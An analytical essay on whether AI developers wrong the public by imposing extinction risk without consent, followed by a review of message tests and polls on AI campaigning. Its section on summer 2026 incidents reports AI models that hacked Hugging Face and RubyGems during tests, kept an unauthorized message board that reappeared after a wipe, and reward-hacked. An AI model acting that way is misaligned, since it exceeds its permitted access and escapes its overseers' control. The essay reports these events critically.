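Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue instead, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, consent hardly matters, because a majority that voted to build it would die along with the minority. Soares has since raised a moral question too. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he asks whether it is moral to build a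 technology that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than your competitors, and whether being paid billions of dollars changes the answer. He is not sure, but he is sure that anyone who takes on this responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

The demand for consent is most explicit in a statement organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, said in the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Bloomberg's *Prince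 Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on October 22, 2025, and the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, later counted more than 50,000 signatories.

### What the developers admit

AI developers acknowledge the danger. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to make AI do what people intend, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He said the risk from current models was low, but he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI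 systems help to build more capable successors. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept developing AI.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more reassuring that month. The journalist Anderson Cooper asked him on television whether he believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares complained that the closest Amodei came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

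An admission like Hubinger's does not prove that the danger is real, but only part of the accusation depends on such proof. Someone who fires a gun at a stranger, believing one chamber is loaded, has done something terrible even if the gun is empty. Accusers of the tobacco companies needed internal documents to show what the companies knew, but AI developers have described the danger in public.

### Eighty million expected deaths

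A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the number of people who died in the Second World War. That figure is an average over possible outcomes, with a 99 percent chance that nobody dies and a 1 percent chance that everyone does. It leaves out the people who would never be born.

The sum counts only the losses. About 60 million people die every year from all causes, and a company that expected its AI to prevent more than 80 million early deaths could argue that the gamble saves lives on balance. Counting expected deaths cannot rule this out, but under the consent argument a company may not gamble with other people's lives without their consent, even when the odds look good.

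The probability is unknown, and estimates vary widely. Hubinger's 10 percent implies 800 million expected deaths. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at almost 100 percent. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has put it below 0.01 percent, or fewer than 800,000 expected deaths. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was 5 percent for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control.

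These estimates differ by a factor of about 10,000, and no one can check them against past cases. Some people reject the whole subject. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Such wide disagreement makes any single figure a poor basis for a campaign, but it does not help the companies much either, because someone who cannot tell whether a risk is 0.01 percent or 10 percent has less reason to go ahead than someone who knows it is 0.01 percent.

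### Why a strict consent rule forbids too much

The moral premise, that nobody may impose risk on others without their consent, needs the most revision. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, and airlines do the same to everyone who lives under a flight path. If everyone needed permission from each person they put at risk, almost nobody could leave home. Limiting the rule to "grave" risks does not help enough, because driving can kill pedestrians and so would still require their consent.

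In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, then asks when that right can be overridden. He argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Driving can pass this test. I may endanger you with my car because you may endanger me with yours, and we both gain from being able to travel. Licenses, speed limits and compulsory insurance keep the exchange reasonably fair.

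Hansson's test is stricter than weighing total harms against total benefits, because the system has to benefit each person exposed, not just people on average. A factory that enriches a city but poisons the residents of one street fails the test, however large the gain. The test is still looser than requiring each person's consent, because one objector can't stop everyone else from driving.

Both developers and critics of superintelligence can appeal to this test. Developers can point to new medicines and cheap expert advice, which could eventually reach nearly everyone. Critics can reply that the benefits are uncertain and the profits go to a few, while a farmer who has never used AI bears the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in San Francisco. The farmer doesn't endanger the shareholder in return, so the risk isn't mutual, and no insurer could compensate anyone after an extinction.

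The result still depends on the disputed probability of extinction. Superintelligence might well be worth the risk even for the farmer if that probability is one in a million, but it is hard to imagine a benefit that would outweigh a 10 percent chance. Hansson's test therefore improves the moral premise but does not settle the factual dispute between the companies and their critics.

### Authorization by vote

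A vote is another way to justify a risk that some people oppose. It gives everyone an equal say without giving anyone a veto, and it lets people who disagree about the size of a danger decide what to do about it. In 1978 Austrians voted, by 50.5 to 49.5 percent, not to open a nuclear power plant that was already finished. The losers could accept the result because their votes had counted as much as the winners'.

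No electorate includes everyone superintelligence would endanger. Americans make up about 4 percent of humanity, so even a unanimous American vote would not establish the consent of the rest. Children and future generations can't vote. A country can close a nuclear plant it regrets opening, but nobody could reverse an extinction. Yampolskiy's objection also applies to a vote, because voters would not know what they were approving.

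The nearest practical equivalent to humanity's consent is a decision by elected governments, which could agree on a treaty. Russell combines this with a technical standard. In a 2026 interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, he said that companies should have to prove that their systems are safe and benefit people. He acknowledged that "safe" is hard to define for AI, though fairly easy for an airplane.

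The companies could answer that governments have had years to stop them and have chosen not to. That is a weak form of consent, since a legislature may be deadlocked. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release. This gives an elected government some say, but only late in the process, and a dangerous model can do harm while its developer is still testing it.

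Campaigners sometimes treat polls as a substitute for a vote. In the Future of Life Institute's own survey, 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current path of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who did not choose the 5 percent option, including any with no opinion. The 64 percent figure is better evidence, but people can easily agree that a dangerous technology should wait until it is safe when they are not asked what they would give up for the delay.

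### Whether people mind involuntary risks more

Campaigners assume that people resent a risk more when they did not choose it. The best-known evidence for this is *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), by the American engineer Chauncey Starr. He estimated the chance of death per hour for activities such as skiing and for technologies such as electric power, then compared it with the monetary value of their benefits. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones that bring similar benefits.

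Starr inferred what risks people accept from the risks they were living with. This works only if people know about those risks and have some power to change them. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly. Their 76 participants, mostly members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses, rated 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The participants considered many of the existing risks too high, so Starr had been wrong to treat them as accepted.

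The participants tolerated more danger from voluntary activities, but also from activities that were familiar, well understood or under their own control. These qualities often go together. A skier, for example, chooses to ski, knows roughly what can go wrong and can slow down. In a 1987 review, Slovic concluded that control, catastrophic potential and fairness also affect which risks people accept. Later studies in this psychometric tradition, which measures attitudes with rating scales, did not support a fixed ratio of 1,000.

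That makes Starr's number unreliable evidence against AI companies. The broader finding is more useful to their critics, because an AI catastrophe would be unfamiliar, hard to control and deadly to everyone at once. Neither result shows that people are right to judge risks this way.

Some regulators set stricter limits for imposed risks, though the difference is much smaller than Starr's ratio. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the upper limit at a 1-in-1,000 chance of death per year for workers in dangerous jobs, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent in a decade is about 1 percent a year, or roughly 100 times the limit for the public. The limits were meant for hazards like chemical plants, where engineers can draw on records of past accidents, whereas this comparison relies on Hubinger's guess.

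### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reported an intrusion into its systems and suspected an AI agent acting on its own. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its technology was responsible (CBS News, *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*). OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI but found it "mind-blowing" that the models had done it all by themselves.

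OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. It described a message board that its models had been using without authorization and which reappeared after a wipe. The factors it discussed included difficult tasks that gave the models no safe way to give up, and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating. The company called the incident a "warning shot" to the world, according to *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (Muncaster, 2026).

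In a similar case two months earlier, OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside systems during its tests. By Anthropic's account, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

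These incidents gave the consent argument an identifiable victim, which it had lacked. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and it was harmed when the test went wrong. The incidents also show that a developer can lose control of a model before releasing it. They are much weaker evidence of extinction risk. A model that breaks into a computer network to complete a task is far less capable than one that could defeat every human effort to stop it, and in these cases people discovered what had happened and responded.

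### The September letter to the Senate

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The phrase contains most of the consent argument, because gambling with other people's lives wrongs them, while gambling with one's own may only be foolish. Hubinger's estimate, given in support of Coxon, meant that a senior employee of one of the accused companies backed the accusation.

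Eight days later, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the U.S. Senate. The letter, published by ARI (2026), short for Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites the summer's incidents and the accounts of whistleblowers. Its signers say that the most advanced AI systems now present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They ask for three things:

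- The government, and not the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators should examine the models, including before release, and companies should have no right to refuse.
- Federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

The signers write that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" because they have released products that endangered users and have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The signers never mention consent, and they do not ask for a ban. In Hansson's terms, they want the equivalent of licenses and speed limits. A company could meet all three demands and keep working toward superintelligence, which would not satisfy the people who signed the 2025 statement.

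Groups that had mostly campaigned on other subjects also made the charge. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that opposes new data centers, called for a halt in November. *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026) describes companies like Anthropic as a threat to the economy, democracy and the planet.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". They say it warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while it weakened its safety promises and lobbied for rules that suited it.

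The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that people who want to build AI as fast as possible and people who want to stop it both signed. The signers could all agree that the company was a villain without agreeing on what it had done wrong. Many came from earlier campaigns against other industries or against other conduct by AI companies, including Bill McKibben, Tristan Harris, who had campaigned against addictive design in social media, Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, and Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild.

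The main charge is hypocrisy, with imposed risk in the background. Showing a gap between what Anthropic says and what it does takes less proof than supporting a claim about extinction. One part of the charge is well documented. In a 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes how the February 2026 version of the policy replaced this promise with goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. The signers also say that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", which is less fair because the company's chief science officer explained the change to Time magazine.

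The organizers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are also racing toward superintelligence, but they single out Anthropic because, they say, only it presents itself as a safety company. Rivals that never promised to pause also can't be accused of breaking that promise. But if companies are condemned more for being candid about danger than for staying silent, they have a reason to say less, and the consent argument would lose the companies' own warnings, which are its best evidence.

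The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, but it did not stop Anthropic's initial public offering. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the offering was the largest ever, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

### What the companies reply

Anthropic answered Coxon by saying that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has always been open about the risks. It also pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. These points are relevant to how large the risk is, but they don't address the complaint that nobody agreed to it.

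A more direct reply is that someone will build superintelligence anyway, so the world is better off if careful people build it first. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a version of this argument when he said it no longer made sense for one company to promise to pause while competitors pressed ahead. If this is true, the careful company may reduce everyone's risk. But each developer can say the same about the others, and every new competitor speeds up the race that the argument is based on. Outsiders also have no good way to check which company is careful.

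The companies have also moved closer to their critics' position. In September Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies and countries to cooperate in pacing the most advanced work, and Anthropic said it would support a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to do so. Amodei told an interviewer that "the government and the public need to have a stake". OpenAI promised stronger security and monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. A common pace would address the worry about competitors and, if governments enforced it, would come closer to public authorization than anything that exists now. Under a purely private agreement, the people at risk would still have no part in the decision.

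### The objection that alarm serves the companies

Some critics of the industry distrust the warnings. On the left, Wimbish and Dayen argue that Coxon's statement set off a "mass panic" in which nobody could make sound policy. They suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI want to slow down because they are spending so much, and they call the proposed coordination among the biggest companies "cartelization". They would rather the government use existing laws. On the right, *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) reports a fear that safety rules would push aside American companies that favor open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Others suspect that the warnings are advertising, because saying a product might end the world makes it sound powerful.

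The events of 2026 fit more than one explanation of AI companies' warnings about risk. After the Hugging Face hack, Combs (2026) asked in a headline, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public that year "given everything happening with safety". That decision looks like a costly sign of sincerity, unless the company's finances were the real reason. Anthropic's record share sale shows that the warnings did not deter investors, but it is not evidence that the warnings attracted them.

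The advertising theory does not easily explain warnings from people who gain little from the companies' success. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Russell and Yampolskiy are professors. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic shortly before the company went public, and wrote that the resignation was "not a marketing stunt", according to The State of AI. But such fears also help advocacy groups raise money, so those groups are not disinterested either.

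A claim can also be true even when it benefits the speaker. Tobacco companies profited from denying that cigarettes caused cancer, and researchers settled the question through medical studies, without relying on anyone's motives. The same approach to AI would give little weight to the companies' statements about extinction and more to outside tests and investigations. That approach weakens the consent argument, which relies on the developers' own admissions.

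The companies are open to blame whether or not they believe their own warnings. If they do, the charge of imposed risk applies, and if they don't, they have deceived the public by frightening it to raise money. The headline of a Current Affairs article, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, relies only on the companies' own words. In August the watchdog group Public Citizen accused the industry of hypocrisy for warning of AI-driven cyberattacks after blocking regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026).

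The objection is most useful for judging remedies. Expensive safety rules, like expensive copyright licenses, could protect the richest companies from competition whether or not the danger is real, and people who fear extinction have noticed this too. In October, the press obtained a leaked draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put ideas it had promoted for months into legal language and did not include everything it wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who takes the risk of extinction seriously, still thought that a company so worried about AI should have asked Congress for much more.

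## What message tests show about AI companies

In a message test, researchers show people a message and record how they react. Campaigners use these tests to choose their wording before they pay for advertisements, and several organizations have run them on messages about AI. Warnings about jobs, children and stolen creative work have mostly done better than warnings about extinction. But those results predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. A small study from that summer suggests that a real incident makes catastrophe more believable.

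### Jobs, children and extinction in an American test

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Respondents said which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

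The test used MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, in which people repeatedly pick the most and the least compelling message from a small set. Suppose that 100 smokers each see the same four messages about quitting. The simplest score for a message is the number of people who pick it as most compelling minus the number who pick it as least compelling. With invented numbers, it looks like this:

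| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoking causes cancer | 45 | 10 | +35 |
| Cigarette companies lied to you | 30 | 15 | +15 |
| Smoking costs you $3,000 a year | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| Smoking makes your clothes smell | 10 | 50 | −40 |

A smoker who picks cancer as the most compelling of four messages and smell as the least compelling has ranked five of the six possible pairs. Only the order of the other two messages, about lies and cost, remains unknown. The method also forces people to choose, whereas people who rate messages one at a time may give all of them high marks. In the AI test, each person answered 15 such questions, each with four randomly selected messages, so every message appeared about 3,500 times.

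Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and existential risk came last. The three messages about children got similar scores, which suggests that for this theme the subject matters more than the wording. Mental health did badly mainly because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can lower a theme's average a lot, and this may have happened to existential risk too.

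The ranking also varied with age and politics. People over 65 responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, while those aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The paper's abstract puts existential risk last in every group, but in the detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

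Fear for jobs is common enough to explain why the winning message did best. In March 2026, 70 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that advances in AI would probably reduce the number of jobs. But a compelling message may not lead to political action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about work but rarely saw it as a reason to contact a politician. They often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

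MaxDiff scores also only compare themes with each other, so they don't show how persuasive jobs or extinction is on its own. Extinction could come last and still persuade many people. The six themes only partly match the charges against AI companies, since none covered creative work and a message can warn that AI might kill everyone without accusing a company of anything.

Two of the four researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. They take extinction risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to come last. But much of their paper argues that campaigners should talk about something else. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death and underestimate exponential growth, but acknowledge that they have no experiments showing that either tendency explains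 reactions to AI.

### Executives' warnings and a real incident

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people rate a message moment by moment as they hear it. The script began with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, went on to possible catastrophes, and ended with proposed government rules, justified by the claim that the companies were not taking safety seriously.

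The July script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The August script replaced the warnings with a simple account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Talk of catastrophe no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

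The consent argument relies on the developers' own admissions, which do little to convince conservatives if the July result is typical. The August result fits Benford and Snow's condition that a frame's evidence be credible.

The comparison between July and August is weak, however, because Engagious changed other parts of the script too. In the new version, Engagious admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants brought up films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* in response. Engagious also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not believe about themselves. The replacement, that AI is dehumanizing, scored better. Any of these changes could have helped. The summary gives no sample size, no scores and no client. To isolate the effect of the incident, researchers would need to randomly split a large sample between two scripts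 that differ only in the passage about it.

In the July round, participants supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. A campaign for rules like these may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction, though a campaign to ban superintelligence probably would.

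Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals, including a woman who asked "Who's regulating the regulators?", doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

Engagious also tested a techno-optimist script that promised rapid gains in health, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of these promises. They also doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem or serve as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But the firm was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and the industry might have written a better script.

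### Five messages in Britain

The survey behind *UK Compass* included a much larger dial test, with nearly 2,800 British adults in late 2025. They listened to five recorded messages in random order and rated how persuasive each was on a slider from 0 to 100. The slider started at 50, the neutral point, and they had to move it at least every two seconds. After each message they gave a second, more considered rating. The messages made these proposals:

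- Copyright: AI companies must get consent and pay before they use people's work.
- Independent regulator: a public body gets the power to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems.
- Workers: workers and unions get a say in how companies use AI.
- Long-term risk: the country builds safeguards now to keep AI under human control.
- Innovation and growth: the government encourages AI with flexible rules based on risk.

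The copyright message got the highest considered rating, 75.4, followed by the regulator at 72.7 and workers at 72.2. Innovation and growth got the lowest, 67.1. The steepest rise in any message was 11.6 points in eight seconds, when the copyright recording called the companies' conduct "robbery". This is the best evidence so far that the charge of theft persuades people, in addition to drawing signatures from famous musicians. Copyright also scored above 80 with both groups that the researchers consider most likely to switch parties.

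The researchers conclude that the best messages name who is responsible, describe a concrete harm and offer a clear remedy. This advice is sensible and close to Entman's definition of a frame, but it is hard to establish from five messages that also differ in subject, wording and policy. The researchers describe the innovation message as the only one without a villain, so the long-term message had one, yet people responded to it least while they listened. It stood at 53.9 after ten seconds, at least seven points behind all the others, and ended at 66.1. Researchers could isolate the villain's effect by testing the copyright message with and without the accusation of robbery.

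The dial scores are also hard to interpret. When the workers' message said that "global corporations want to replace British workers with AI", the scores of two groups fell below 50. The researchers take this as disapproval of the corporations rather than of the message, and they may be right, because the scores recovered once the message reached its remedy. But they also treat the rise at the word "robbery" as a success. If a rise and a fall can both count as success, the dial cannot show that an accusation has failed, so the ratings people gave afterwards are easier to trust.

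The innovation message started with the highest ratings, but two groups rated it lower once they had time to reflect, and Green voters gave it only 59.3. Most groups found the long-term message more persuasive on reflection, and the group most hostile to AI eventually gave it 77. Even the innovation message stayed well above the neutral point, so the British result damages the industry's case less than Engagious's findings do.

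Participants in focus groups in April 2026 rejected the idea that humans could lose control of AI. One woman compared it to the Y2K scare, and another said that people could simply pull the plug. The focus groups and the dial test took place before the attack on Hugging Face, so the same people might answer differently now.

Another part of the survey suggests that fear of AI could be a more effective message than the dial test implies. The researchers tested two arguments for regulation, one about wealth and one about an AI takeover, against an argument for innovation. Both beat it easily, and among the most populist respondents the takeover argument did slightly better than the one about wealth.

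*UK Compass* is both research and a campaigning document that advises politicians, activists and funders on how to win support for stronger rules. Its recommended structure of "values, villain, vision" follows principles its authors had already tested in other projects, so they were likely to notice evidence that supported it.

### Blaming users, companies or the machine

A villain frame needs an audience willing to blame the company. The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to talk about social problems, thinks many people are not. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a common belief that technology is objective and meant to be helpful. People who think this way see harm as an exception and blame whoever misused the AI, rather than the company that made it or the market it was made for. The institute found this pattern in how people reason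 but does not give the percentage of people who think this way.

One of the institute's recommended messages says that a "handful of powerful companies" control AI. In interviews, people who read messages about power were more likely to think of remedies such as better regulation of the industry. The institute also suggests explaining that AI "echoes" society's biases. It warns that people may blame individual programmers if campaigners don't make clear that the biases come from society.

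FrameWorks also recommends that campaigners define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data and is not conscious as humans are. Participants who had said that AI might take over seemed reassured by this definition and began to talk about how humans could control AI. FrameWorks considers that progress because it wants people to think about biased decisions in policing, health insurance and child welfare, but it would be a setback for a campaign about extinction. The definition is also a poor reason to feel safe, because a system doesn't have to be conscious to be dangerous. For example, explaining how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face didn't require showing that they were conscious.

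The research involved 8,255 people, but much of it is old. According to the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement, 7,867 of them took part in survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, around the time ChatGPT was released. Interviews continued until August 2024. Since then the public has learned much more about AI companies, partly from lawsuits, and may blame them more readily.

Some people seem to blame the software itself. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. About 65 percent agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, and only 11 percent disagreed. Some respondents may have meant the companies behind the systems. If others meant the software, campaigners have a problem, because software cannot be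 fined and has no reputation with investors.

*UK Compass* therefore advises campaigners never to describe AI as the one doing something. An experiment with 815 Americans suggests that this wording matters less than campaigners might expect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 of them seven or eight pages about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half the texts used humanlike language, such as "how they think", and the others avoided it. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by their responsibility for the harm in short scenarios. Humanlike language made no detectable difference to whom they blamed, and little or none to their other opinions. Hearing such language every day for years could have a larger effect.

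The other 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing, but they did not hold developers more responsible. So people can become more afraid of AI without blaming the companies more, as Gamson's work on injustice would predict for a warning that does not focus on a culprit.

The evidence that answers about developers did not change is modest. By the researchers' calculations, those answers fitted no change only about three times better than a real change, whereas the answers about society fitted a real change about 147,000 times better than no change. Some of the scenarios were also trivial, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, and reading about human extinction gives people no reason to think differently about a mistake like that.

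### Distrust, risk and support for regulation

Campaigners usually attack a company's reputation to get something from governments. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, give some reason to doubt that this works. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Support for regulating AI was strong in every country. People who saw AI as a high risk or knew more about it were more likely to support regulation. But people who distrusted technology firms supported regulation no more than people who trusted them.

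A campaign that only makes people distrust AI companies might therefore not increase support for rules, while one that convinces them AI is dangerous might increase it a lot. However, the analysis compared people who saw the same level of risk in AI. If distrust of the companies leads people to see AI as riskier, and so to want rules, that would count as an effect of perceived risk, not of distrust. The survey also measured each person's opinions only once, so it cannot show what would happen if a campaign changed them.

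The study also included an experiment in which people chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The gap between government and company control was only about 3 points, and Brazilians slightly preferred to let the companies regulate themselves. If most people saw AI companies as villains, they would presumably have objected more to leaving them in charge.

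The most direct evidence that an accusation can change support for regulation concerns the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's high energy use, read about how AI can save energy, or read nothing. They registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterward.

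The negative text lowered people's opinion of AI's environmental impact by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100. It raised their support for environmental regulation of AI companies by only about 5 points, from 42 among those who read nothing. A message can greatly change people's beliefs about AI while only slightly changing what they want the government to do. This may be partly because many of them already wanted regulation.

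The positive text improved people's opinion of AI's environmental impact by 21 points and made them more willing to buy AI-controlled refrigerators and thermostats, so optimistic messages can persuade people. Its main claim, that AI can make buildings more efficient, was narrower than the claims in the techno-optimist script that Engagious tested, and may have been easier to believe than a promise of much longer lives.

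Brodeur and colleagues attributed the texts to either a scientist or a journalist, and this made almost no difference. Their result is a reason for caution in explaining why the conservatives dismissed warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Those conservatives may have distrusted the speakers, or they may have wanted an example no matter who was speaking. Engagious did not give them the same warning from anyone else, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

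### What polls about extinction measure

In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). That seems hard to reconcile with the last place of existential risk in the MaxDiff test. One reason is that people can be concerned about something without wanting to act on it. The wording of the question also makes a large difference:

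| Poll | What people said | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov | They are concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

People agree more readily that AI "could threaten" survival than that a technology "will cause" the end of humanity. YouGov's question covered every technology, including nuclear weapons, and still drew much less agreement. The polls also took place at different times, and Quinnipiac's followed a summer of alarming news, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference comes from wording and how much from events.

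The poll for the magazine The Argument also asked 3,008 registered voters which issues mattered most to them. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 6 percent put AI among their top two. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction but did not rank it as a top issue, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction.

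The title's "don't care" goes too far. These voters may think extinction is a long way off, or that no politician can prevent it. They may also agree with the statement in a survey without believing it the way they believe their rent will go up. A campaign about extinction would have to persuade many people who already agree with the statement to treat the matter as urgent. The poll ended in early June, before the Hugging Face attack, which may have made the matter seem more urgent to some of them.

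### The untested charge of imposed risk

None of these tests included the full consent argument. The British copyright message was a demand for consent to the use of people's work, which is easier to picture than consent to a chance of extinction. The Engagious script included an accusation that companies neglect safety, and the MaxDiff test covered existential risk as a theme. The results do not show how people would respond to an accusation like Jacob Coxon's that the companies are "gambling with our lives".

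Researchers could test whether a moral accusation adds anything to fear of AI. They could give everyone the same facts about the danger, tell a randomly chosen half that nobody had asked the public, and compare the two groups' anger at the companies and support for stopping them. If the groups answered alike, the accusation would add little to the fear. If Gamson is right, the accusation might work better than a plain warning.

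Some evidence suggests that people would resist a moral frame. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, only 24 percent of Americans agreed that creating AI is a matter of right and wrong, while 39 percent disagreed. About 27 percent said it is wrong to create AI whatever the benefits, but 36 percent said it would be irresponsible not to. Those questions were about AI in general, including photo apps and film recommendations. People may judge superintelligence more harshly, especially if they learn that its developers consider it dangerous.

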